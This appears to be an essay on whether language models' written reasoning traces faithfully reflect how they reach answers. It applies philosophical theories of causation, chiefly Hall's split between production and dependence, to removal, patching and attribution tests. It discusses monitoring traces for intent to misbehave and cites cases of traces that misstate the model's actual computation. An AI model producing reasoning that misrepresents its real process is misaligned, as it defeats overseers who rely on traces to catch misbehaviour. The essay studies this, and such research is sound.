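# Production and Dependence: Two Accounts of Causation and the Faithfulness of Written AI Reasoning

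## Written reasoning and the case in dispute

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. A model adding two numbers may split one of them into hundreds, tens and units, write a running total after each addition, and then state the sum. Users first got models to write traces by prompting them to think step by step, which improved results on problems with several stages. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long traces.

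The traces look like explanations, and people would like to use them that way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investment in automated monitors that scan a model's trace for an intent to misbehave. Such monitors are much less useful if the trace has no bearing on what the model does, so researchers test traces by removing or changing part of the text and checking whether the answer changes. The result is hard to interpret when a sentence is used in the calculation that yields the answer, yet the answer stays the same without it. Philosophers know cases with this structure well, and Ned Hall has argued that they involve two separate causal relations, production and dependence.

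### How a model writes a trace and reads it back

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around the model uses these scores to pick one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the result. The model produces the trace and the answer by this same procedure, and only formatting marks separate them.

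Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer then computes something and adds the result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

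$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the calculation that the layer performs. The final state is thus the original encoding plus everything that the layers added on the way. The model turns the final vector at the last position into the scores for the next token. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

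Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Two contributions that favour the same next token can also add up in the same vector.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several units, or heads, that work in parallel. For a position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that it can draw on, extracts a vector $v_j$ from each of them, and forms the weighted sum

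$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

which it then converts and adds to the residual stream at $i$. When interpretability researchers speak of one position "reading" another, they mean this transfer. Reading in this sense is only the beginning of use. A head may bring over the number 644 and no later layer may do anything with it.

Information can flow only forwards through the text, from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the entire text so far. When the model answers, that text includes the question and every step of the trace, and the attention heads can read the question as directly as they read the trace. A picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace is therefore wrong about the architecture. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls that picture naive, and describes some of the best-known work on unfaithful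 traces as, in essence, testing and rejecting it.

Korbak and colleagues give an architectural reason why a model would need the trace. Within one pass, information moves only up through the layers. A result that appears in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can fit therefore has to go through the text, and the trace serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning merely because it tends to. Adding two three-digit numbers could well be such a task, in which case the model could reach the answer either through the trace or within its layers.

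### What faithfulness requires

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which concerns explanations of language software in general. The paper calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. If developers train a separate program on explanations that humans wrote, it will learn to produce convincing text about a model's decisions, with no guarantee that the text matches how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since a person who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree,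 because every explanation is an approximation that loses something, and practically every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

Nobody has a direct way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

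*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats the faithfulness of a reasoning trace as the extent to which its stated steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually uses. This can be divided into two conditions. The causal condition is that a step played a part in how the model reached its answer, and the content condition is that the step played the part its words describe.

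Filler text shows how a step could meet the causal condition but fail the other. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues of the evidence against traces, cites experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless tokens, such as dots, before answering. The dots helped, presumably by giving the network more positions at which to compute, but they describe no reasoning. A line of arithmetic could help in the same way, and a reader would then be wrong to conclude that the model relied on the arithmetic.

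The content condition can also fail because the words misstate the calculation. Arcuschin and colleagues found such a case in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a school problem in which 70 bananas have been eaten and twice as many remain. The model wrote that the number remaining, y, equals 2 × y, which holds only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning a correction, so the computation that led to 140 did not follow the equation it had written.

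Researchers disagree about whether a trace that leaves something out is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a transformer does many things in parallel and that a linear text has to compress them, so a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues do require completeness, although not a one-to-one match with the internal computation. The disagreement matters for any model with two routes to an answer, because its trace will normally describe only one of them.

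Barez and colleagues also distinguish a causal trace from a faithful one, much as the two conditions do, but they define a trace as causal if modifying or removing its steps would change the output. The causal condition above requires only that the step played a part. A definition should not settle in advance whether these are equivalent, because that is the question in dispute.

### Removal tests and patching

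A removal test deletes, blanks or corrupts a step in a reasoning trace and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made such interventions common. The researchers' changes included inserting mistakes into traces and paraphrasing them. They found that models relied heavily on the trace in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

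One version is simple enough to write as a formula. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with three dots. If $\hat{y}$ is the answer with the original trace and $\hat{y}_{corr}$ the answer with the dots, the rule is

$$F = 1 \text{ if } \hat{y}_{corr} \neq \hat{y}, \text{ and } F = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means faithful and 0 unfaithful. They use this as one measure among several and warn against relying on any single kind of test. Barez and colleagues apply the same logic to a single step. In their example, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and a tester deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model still gives 12. They conclude that it was not relying on the step, in a paragraph that also says models may hold several routes to the same result and that one can step in when another is blocked. The second observation weakens the first. If another route can step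 in after the deletion, the unchanged answer tells us little about which route the model used before it.

Removal tests also have a practical weakness. A trace with a passage deleted or oddly paraphrased may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text.

Researchers can run comparable tests inside the network. The cruder method, ablation, replaces some of the network's internal values, called activations, with zeros or an average. Patching is more selective because it copies activations from one run into another whose input differs in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both call for a place, so patching between them isolates the parts of the model that deal with the particular landmark,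 rather than those that handle grammar or the fact that the answer is a location.

The Colosseum prompt gives the clean run, and the Louvre prompt gives the corrupted run. In noising, a researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run and sees which of them stop the model from saying "Rome", to find what is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run and sees which of them bring "Rome" back, to find what is sufficient to restore it. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) also labels noising and denoising as measures of "necessity" and "sufficiency", and offers ablation with zeros as a third mode.

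The two directions can give opposite verdicts on the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a small circuit in which components A and B feed into C:

| How A and B feed C | Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Restore A alone in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The behaviour breaks | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs either A or B | Nothing changes, because B is still intact | The behaviour returns |

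In the second row, A carries the right signal in the clean run, but a removal test misses it entirely. This also happens in real models, where Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when an ablation disrupts the heads that normally perform it. Backup heads tend to replace only part of the lost contribution, about 70 per cent in one set of experiments they cite, so a test that measures scores usually still detects the original head. A test that records only whether the final answer changed could miss it.

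Denoising is also limited because it shows only that a component can bring about the answer when the rest of the run is corrupted, not that the component did so in the clean run.

### The sum 204 + 443

The example used from here on is a sum from *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026). Kang, Musker and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, "What is 204 + 443?" and told it to add step by step. In the trace, the model splits 443 into 400, 40 and 3, then writes 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644 and 644 + 3 = 647. They chose three-digit addition because the model might be able to do it without written steps, which leaves it open whether the model uses the steps when it writes them. Lanham and colleagues had already found less faithful reasoning, by their own measures, on easier versions of addition tasks.

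The disputed case uses this trace, but its other details are stipulated. Kang and colleagues edit numbers in the trace in their main experiments, while the deletion below is a thought experiment. Suppose for simplicity that each number is one token. The answer position is the point just after "644 + 3 =", where the model is about to write 647 for the first time. The later appearances of 647, including the one the user sees, are copies.

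On the first run, the trace is intact. Attention heads at the answer position copy 644 and the 3 from earlier in the text. Later layers combine the two, and their output gives 647 the highest score, so the model writes 647.

On the second run a researcher deletes "644" in both places where it occurs and leaves everything else alone. The model again writes 647. This time it has added 204 and 443 straight from the question, by a backup route, meaning a second way to the same answer that takes over when the first is disturbed. (The text still contains 604 and 40, from which the model could have rebuilt the missing total. The case assumes that it did not, though 644 would have proved dispensable either way.)

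It is unclear from the description whether the direct addition was idle until the deletion or was already running on the first run and also pushing the output towards 647.

Applied to a single step, the rule that an unchanged answer means an unfaithful trace counts against "644". Barez and colleagues' reading of the square root example would imply that the model never relied on the step. But on the first run the model took the number 644 from the page and added 3 to it, as the words "644 + 3 = 647" describe, so the content condition seems fully satisfied. The causal condition is harder to judge, because the step helped produce the answer but the answer would have been the same without it. This leaves open whether the trace was faithful on the first run.

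## Counterfactual dependence and the causes it misses

The verdict that "644" did nothing on the first run follows from a theory of causation, though researchers who run removal tests seldom state it. On that theory, a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), calls the plainest version the simple analysis. An event $c$ is a cause of an event $e$ if and only if $c$ and $e$ are wholly distinct, both occur, and

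$$\neg O(c) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg O(e)$$

where $O(c)$ means that $c$ occurs, and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that ..., then it would be the case that ...". In words, if $c$ had not occurred, $e$ would not have occurred.

The requirement that cause and effect be distinct excludes trivial cases. In an example from Collins, Hall and Paul's *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Suzy slams a door. She could not have slammed it without shutting it, but the shutting did not cause the slamming. In the same way, writing 647 is part of writing the line "644 + 3 = 647", so the line is not a cause of the model's writing 647, but the earlier number, 644, could be.

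The conditional must also be read in a way that excludes what philosophers call backtracking, which is arguing from an event's absence back to a difference in its causes. An example is reasoning that if the model had not written 644, the question must have been a different sum, and so the answer would not have been 647. If backtracking were allowed, every correct step would count as a cause of the answer, even one that the model never used. To exclude it, Hall and Collins and colleagues take the state of the world at the time of $c$, change it just enough that $c$ does not occur, let the new state develop under the actual laws, and see whether $e$ still occurs.

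This is very nearly a description of a removal test. The researcher keeps the question and the earlier steps fixed, changes one step, and runs the model forward with the same weights, which correspond to the laws. The recipe does not specify what should replace the missing event. David Lewis, who did most to develop counterfactual theories of causation, wrote that we imagine the event cleanly excised from history. Collins and colleagues doubt that this is clear, and ask whether we should fill the region with vacuum. The researcher has the same difficulty in choosing whether to replace a step with a gap, a row of dots or a wrong number.

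### The simple analysis in use

Lanham and colleagues ran their main tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged about four sentences. In Early Answering, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In Adding Mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued the trace from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and then chose the option 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2% it had chosen before.

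On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of mostly easy science questions. When adding more of the trace no longer changed the answer, Lanham and colleagues inferred that the reasoning was post hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was already guaranteed. But they noted that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process.

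Even so, an answer can be "guaranteed" in two ways. The model may have settled it before writing the trace. Or the model may use the trace to reach the answer but have a second route that would produce the same answer without it, in which case the trace is not post hoc. This distinction affects one of the best-known findings of Lanham and colleagues. On sums of two to sixteen numbers, larger models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often than smaller ones, and answers also matched more often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues read this as more post-hoc reasoning. But a model that is better at adding within its layers also has a more reliable second route, so the measure would rise even if the model used its traces exactly as before.

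Current work still relies on the same inference. Kang and colleagues changed a digit in one step of 256 standardised additions and looked at the number the model wrote next. If the model gave its original output, they inferred that the output did not causally depend on the step, which is correct as a claim about dependence. On average, the altered digit carried through in 39.3% of cases. When the model had only to copy out the finished sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time. From the other half, they concluded that the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. The test does not establish that conclusion, which is about the route that produced the answer in the undisturbed run. Their later experiments led them to doubt that a disturbed run is a guide to an undisturbed one.

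*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests whether the steps that come after a model seems committed to an answer are unread or merely unnecessary. The experimenters replaced each such step with text of equal length from another problem and kept the rest of the trace. Over 1,733 cases, accuracy changed by −0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a neighbouring step in the same way changed it by −0.020. The paper describes the content of the late steps as causally inert. The results show that accuracy did not depend on those words, but they would be the same if the model had read and used a step and had a good backup for it. The experiment therefore does not distinguish unread steps from unnecessary ones.

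Some refinements of these tests remove specific confounds. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that corruption tests largely track where the answer appears in the text, because the model tends to copy a result that the trace states outright, even when earlier steps have been corrupted. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the two older tests by corrupting a step and cutting off everything after it, so that later text cannot repair the damage. Neither refinement stops the model from going back to the question and solving it another way.

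### Early preemption and chains of dependence

The simple analysis fails when a backup cause is present. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) gives a standard example. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot, yet the shot plainly killed him. Cases like this, in which the backup is cut off before the effect occurs, are called early preemption.

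In 1973 Lewis repaired the account by defining causation in terms of chains of dependence. An event $c$ causes $e$ if there are events $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ such that $d_1$ depends on $c$, each later event depends on the one before it, and $e$ depends on $d_n$. In the assassin's case one intermediate event is enough, namely the bullet's presence in mid-air, $d$. Without the shot, there would have been no bullet in the air. If the bullet had vanished in flight, the victim would have lived, because the supervisor had already held fire by then. This second step requires the ban on backtracking. Someone who reasoned that a missing bullet means a missing shot would conclude that the supervisor would have fired, so the death would not depend on the bullet.

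The same repair yields a test for the sum 204 + 443. Let $d$ be the state of the vector at the answer position after some middle layer, once attention has brought 644 there. The researcher first deletes "644" from the text and checks that this state changes. Then, in a fresh run with the trace intact, the researcher overwrites the part of the state that carries 644 and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model dropped the direct addition before that layer, it has no other source for 647 and no longer gives that answer. Each link would then hold, and "644" would count as a cause even though deleting it from the text doesn't change the answer.

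However, defining causation as a chain of dependence admits too many causes, because it makes causation transitive: whenever $a$ causes $b$ and $b$ causes $c$, $a$ causes $c$. Hitchcock repeats an example of Hall's in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, which depends on the boulder, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. A reasoning trace can have the same structure. Suppose the model writes 634 by mistake, adds "wait, that should be 644", and goes on to the right answer, 647. Without the correction it would have written 637, and without the mistake there would have been no correction. The mistake would therefore be a cause of the right answer under the chain test.

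Defenders of transitivity can accept this result and explain away the intuition. In *How effects depend on their causes, why causal transitivity fails*, Björnsson reports that Hall responds this way to the case of a train switched between two tracks that rejoin before the station. Björnsson argues instead that a good theory should respect the common judgement that the switching did not cause the arrival. Hitchcock uses the philosophical form of a held-fixed test rather than chains of dependence. On his account, the trainee's shot is a cause because the victim would have lived if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held fire.

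### Late preemption and influence

In late preemption, the backup cause is still on its way when the effect occurs, and no chain of dependence links the actual cause to the effect. In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, or if her rock had disappeared at any point in its flight, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on her throw or on any event between the throw and the shattering.

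Something similar could happen inside a single pass of a transformer. Suppose that the calculation from the trace makes 647 the leading candidate by layer 20, and that a slower direct addition would supply 647 at layer 24 but writes nothing if the number is already there. Overwriting the 644 at any layer before the 20th would then not change the final answer, because the direct addition would supply 647 instead. The chain test would return a null result at all of those layers.

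Lewis first responded with the idea of quasi-dependence. Suzy's throw and the flight of her rock form a process. In a world where Billy stayed at home, a process just like it would show ordinary dependence. If whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself, and not on its surroundings, then her throw is a cause in both worlds. Applying this to the trace would mean comparing the calculation from 644 to 647 with a matching calculation in a model that cannot add directly. The comparison works only if the two calculations match, and a final answer is not enough to establish that.

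In 2000 Lewis proposed a different account, based on influence. An event $c$ influences $e$ if a substantial range of slightly different versions of $c$ would have been followed by correspondingly different versions of $e$, so that whether, when and how $e$ happens varies with whether, when and how $c$ happens. On this account, $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of influence runs from $c$ to $e$. Had Suzy thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have shattered earlier or differently, whereas small changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

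In the trace, a researcher would replace 644 with 643, 645 or 654 and see whether the model writes 646, 648 or 657. The researcher could also record the score given to 647 and the layer at which 647 first scores highest, which correspond to the "how" and the "when". This could work where deletion fails, because a model might fall back on direct addition when a number is missing but use a wrong number that looks normal. Lanham and colleagues found that inserted mistakes changed answers more than truncation did on all eight sets of questions, by their summary measure. But a wrong number can also change the answer of a model that would never have used the right one, so part of that difference may come from the intervention itself.

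Defining causation as influence also counts too many things as causes. In Björnsson's example, rain delays a forest fire and alters its course, but we do not call the rain a cause of the fire. Similarly, changing a comma in a trace may shift the scores slightly even if the comma is not part of the calculation.

### The Smart Rock

Hall credits the philosopher Stephen Yablo with a case that raises the opposite problem for the influence account, which here misses a real cause. Billy now throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, an onboard computer and a propulsion system, and is programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly how and when it actually does. Suzy's throw is good, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. If her rock had strayed at any point, the Smart Rock would have intervened and produced an identical shattering. The shattering therefore doesn't vary at all with Suzy's throw,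 even though her rock breaks the bottle.

The case is fanciful, but Collins and colleagues reach the same result with ordinary signals. Suppose the signal that causes the effect also slows a backup signal, which would otherwise have arrived at exactly the same moment as the first. No theory that identifies causes by the difference they make to the timing or manner of the effect can then identify the first signal as the cause.

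A perfect Smart Rock for "644" would be a backup that gave 647 the same score at the same layer however the trace was changed. Backup heads are less exact, since they usually restore only part of what an ablation removes. But if a test records only the chosen answer, any backup that keeps 647 in first place has the same effect on the result as a perfect Smart Rock.

Error correction comes close to this in practice. Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, took school mathematics problems that GPT-4 had solved correctly, altered one number in the trace by at most three, and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 68% of cases the error did not reach the answer. The rate was still 65% on problems that GPT-4 could solve only with a trace, so most single alterations made no difference to the answer even where the trace as a whole did. A reader of the work suggested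 that the model treats the wrong number as a typing error and continues as if the original number were there. If so, altering a number triggers a correction that hides the number's role in producing the answer.

*CRoS* (2026) examines the effects of using tests like these as training rewards, so that a model scores well when changes to its trace change its answer. Rewards based on truncation led to shorter and less informative traces, which often failed to derive the answer explicitly. Rewards based on Adding Mistakes led to less exploration and less self-correction. One would expect this if self-correction is a backup, because a model that repairs errors shows little dependence on any one step, and the reward penalises that.

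### Four structures with one result

When the deletion of "644" leaves 647 in place, at least four arrangements could be responsible.

In a *working trace*, the model calculates 647 from 644, and the direct addition would supply 647 only if that calculation failed. This is preemption, with the trace in Suzy's position. In an *idle trace*, the direct addition supplies 647, and the calculation from 644 is the backup. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that researchers have decoded a model's final answer from its activations before the trace mentions it, which fits an idle trace. This evidence is not decisive, because the model may not go on to use the answer that researchers can decode.

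With *two active routes*, both calculations run and both deliver 647, each strongly enough to decide the answer by itself. This is symmetric overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates it with a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, and concludes that an intervention without effect does not show that the component had no causal role. Hitchcock reports that Lewis had no clear intuitions about such cases and did not use them to guide his theory. In a *discarded reading*, attention copies 644 to the answer position, but later layers do not use it, and the direct addition alone supplies the answer.

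The table shows what would follow if a researcher could switch each route off cleanly, and if there were no third route.

| Structure | Trace route off | Direct addition off | Both off | Did 644 help to produce 647? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working trace | 647 | 647 | Answer lost | Yes |
| Idle trace | 647 | 647 | Answer lost | No |
| Two active routes | 647 | 647 | Answer lost | Yes, along with the direct addition |
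| Discarded reading | 647 | Answer lost | Answer lost | No |

Switching off the direct addition distinguishes the discarded reading from the other three structures. Those three give identical results in every column, although they differ on whether 644 had any causal role. So even a complete set of on-and-off tests on the two routes cannot settle the disputed case.

Gao's proposed remedy has the same limit. He pointed out that if a model takes a vote among several places in its text, changing any one of them has little effect even though it uses them all, and he suggested Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Write $v(S)$ for the result when only the routes in the set $S$ are on, with 1 for 647 and 0 for anything else. With a trace route $T$ and a direct route $D$, the trace's share of the credit is

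$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{T,D\}) - v(\{D\})]$$

This averages the difference the trace makes when it is added first and when it is added second. The share is correctly 0 for a discarded reading, but it is ½ for the other three structures, so an idle trace receives as much credit as a working one. Gao himself warned that the values may not match the actual flow of information in the model.

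### Redundancy inside networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought these philosophical problems to interpretability research, arguing that the field takes counterfactual theories for granted and inherits their blind spots. His central example resembles Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit in which either of two components is enough. Two neurons, $A_1$ and $A_2$, can each bring a third, $B$, close to its maximum, and together they push it only slightly higher. A simple version is

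$$B = \min(A_1 + A_2,\, 1)$$

with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either to zero leaves $B$ at 1, and only setting both to zero brings it down. Mueller argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but that redundancy is common in networks, as one can see from how much of a network developers can prune without much loss of performance. Ablating one component at a time would also miss causes systematically, since a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

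He is more hopeful about preemption, perhaps too hopeful. He writes that simple ablation would find the component that produces the output and miss only the backup. That is right when the backup is partial and the researcher measures scores. But when the backup is complete, as in the assassin's case, ablating the active component changes nothing, so the researcher finds neither component.

Mueller also argues that dependence is not always transitive. An output may depend on $B$, and $B$ on $A$, without the output depending on $A$. Transitivity is guaranteed only under special conditions, for instance when $A$ can set $B$ to any of its values and every path from $A$ to the output runs through $B$. In a neural network, many neurons act on $B$ at once and the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so he recommends assuming that dependence is not transitive unless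 $B$ is a bottleneck. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer would be a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret. A step in a reasoning trace is not one, because later tokens can attend directly to the question.

Mueller illustrates the problem with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had kept only components whose ablation changed the final output. It included a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence" that appeared to have no inputs. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found its sources: detectors for particular numbers in the lowest layer, then detectors for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The earlier analysis had missed these parts of the mechanism because it measured only effects on the output.

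Based on the two arguments, he recommends that researchers keep some components that affect only other components, and treat each link in a causal diagram as local. They should inject activity into inactive components as well as ablate active ones. They should also intervene on combinations of components, using greedy searches because testing every combination is not feasible. He also suggests using more varied data and building toy models with known redundancy to check their methods against.

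Later work has taken up the advice on combinations, or arrived at it independently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a network into small components and requires that every subset containing the important ones be able to reproduce the output. It tests this with random partial ablations and with ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) remove many steps of a reasoning trace together. They first restrict the data to problems that the model usually gets wrong without a trace, and discard steps that simply state the answer. They then delete steps for as long as the model still answers correctly. On one set of competition problems, about a quarter of the reasoning needed to reach the answer remained. In a separate experiment, they altered one step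 at a time, and the model could recover the answer from the others.

These controls exclude some backup routes, in particular answering directly from the question, but whether a step can be removed still doesn't show whether the model used it. Nikankin and colleagues define an important step as one whose removal prevents the correct answer. If two steps in a trace each supply the same number, the procedure can discard either one, including the one the model read. Injection, like denoising, also picks out backups that the model didn't use.

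Mueller still defends counterfactual methods. He says many rival theories are appealing because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in fields such as medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's history. A network, however, can be rerun with any value changed. He thinks theories based on regular succession reduce to correlation. For theories based on the transfer of a conserved quantity, he asks what that quantity would be in a transformer. His defence is reasonable within limits, because the table above rules out only tests that switch whole routes on and off, and a researcher with full access to a network can make much finer changes.

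He also qualifies his argument by noting that, as of 2024, researchers had observed preemption in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference that a careful search can find. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a result consistent with this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ablating a feature tied to a particular name lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 on its score scale, and the paper concludes that such features contribute without being necessary.

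*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) comes closer to a counterexample. Ablating a single unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information, while ablating a block of units did more damage than the single ablations combined. The paper's interpretation is that training spreads each feature over many carriers, none of them necessary. This is strong evidence of redundancy, but it does not demonstrate that two sufficient causes operate at once in an ordinary large model, because the language model tested had specially modified layers and the result does not show that any one carrier would have been sufficient.

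The caveat is less reassuring for reasoning traces than it seems. Suppose that the calculation from 644 adds 5 to the score for the answer 647, that the direct addition adds 4, and that the next-best number has a score of 2. The effects are purely additive, so measuring the score reveals both. But if either one is removed, 647 still wins. Symmetric overdetermination is therefore a problem for a test that records only the answer, even when there is none in the network's scores.

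## Hall's argument that causation comes in two kinds

The attempts to repair the simple analysis rely on assumptions about causation. Chains of dependence help only if causation is transitive, and quasi-dependence helps only if what happens within a process determines whether it is causal. Hall accepts both assumptions, but he argues that they cannot be true of the same relation as the idea behind the simple analysis, that dependence is enough for causation.

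### Five theses

His argument turns on five theses:

- *Transitivity*: a cause of one of an event's causes is also a cause of that event.
- *Locality*: an unbroken sequence of intermediate causes, with no gaps in space or time, links a cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: the events that make up a process, together with the laws of nature, settle its causal structure.
- *Dependence*: if an event *e* depends on a wholly distinct event *c*, then *c* is a cause of *e*.
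- *Omissions*: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

"Cause" here covers every contributing event, including those people would not usually mention. For example, the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning.

Intrinsicness must be stated more carefully, because whether lighting a fuse causes an explosion depends on more than those two events. The fuse must also lead to the bomb. Hall therefore starts with an event *e* and all of its causes back to some earlier time. If an exact duplicate of that structure occurs anywhere under the same laws, the duplicate of each cause is a cause of the duplicate of *e*.

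Locality offers another way to handle preemption. It would distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's, because only Suzy's follows an unbroken path to the shattering of the bottle.

### The bomber and its escort

Suzy is now a pilot on her way to bomb a target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot, whom Hall calls Enemy, comes along. Billy shoots him down, and Suzy bombs the target. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down and the bombing would not have happened. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so according to the Dependence thesis the shot is a cause of it. This is double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

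Suppose the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it. No unbroken sequence of events leads from the shot to the bombing, so counting the shot as a cause conflicts with Locality. Omissions, such as Enemy's failure to approach and to fire, may not fill the gap, because they would be located where Enemy would have attacked. If Suzy would have swerved under attack, that place may be nowhere near the route she actually flew. Hall adds that treating double prevention as action at a distance would make such action commonplace, since even when perfectly elastic balls collide, one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third.

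The conflict with Intrinsicness appears when the story includes Enemy's home base. At the moment of the shot, Enemy was waiting for radio instructions and would have been ordered to attack the nearest target. If the base would instead have ordered him home, he would have posed no threat, and the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot, even though the shot, the crash and Suzy's flight were all the same. Saving Intrinsicness would require counting the intentions of Enemy's commanders among the causes of the bombing, which Hall finds ridiculous. A bomb under Enemy's seat, due to go off seconds after the shot, would also remove the dependence without changing anything in the original process.

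Transitivity leads to a stranger result. Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning, and without it he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot. The shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, so the alarm would be a cause of the bombing. But the alarm only helped create a danger to the bombing, which Billy then removed.

Omissions raise the same problem. Suppose that Enemy's superiors had no interest in Suzy until Billy shot Enemy down. Outraged, they order every available fighter to attack her, but Enemy's was the only one in the area. If absences can be causes, Enemy's absence is a cause of the bombing, and Billy's shot caused that absence. By Transitivity, Billy's shot caused the bombing, although it only provoked a threat that it also happened to remove.

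Hall keeps all five theses by assigning them to two relations:

| | Production | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness | True | False |
| The theses of Dependence and Omissions | False | True |
| Suzy's rock and the shattered bottle | Holds | Does not hold |
| Billy's shot and the bombing | Does not hold | Holds |

Production and dependence usually go together, which would explain why philosophers had not separated them. The distinction also explains divided reactions to some familiar examples. If heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June, the June fire depends on the rain, because without it there would have been no forest left to burn. But the rain did not help produce the fire. The distinction makes omissions less mysterious too. To say that Enemy's absence caused the bombing is only to say that the bombing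 would not have happened if he had been there, which does not require his absence to be a negative event.

### A sentence that only blocks a misreading

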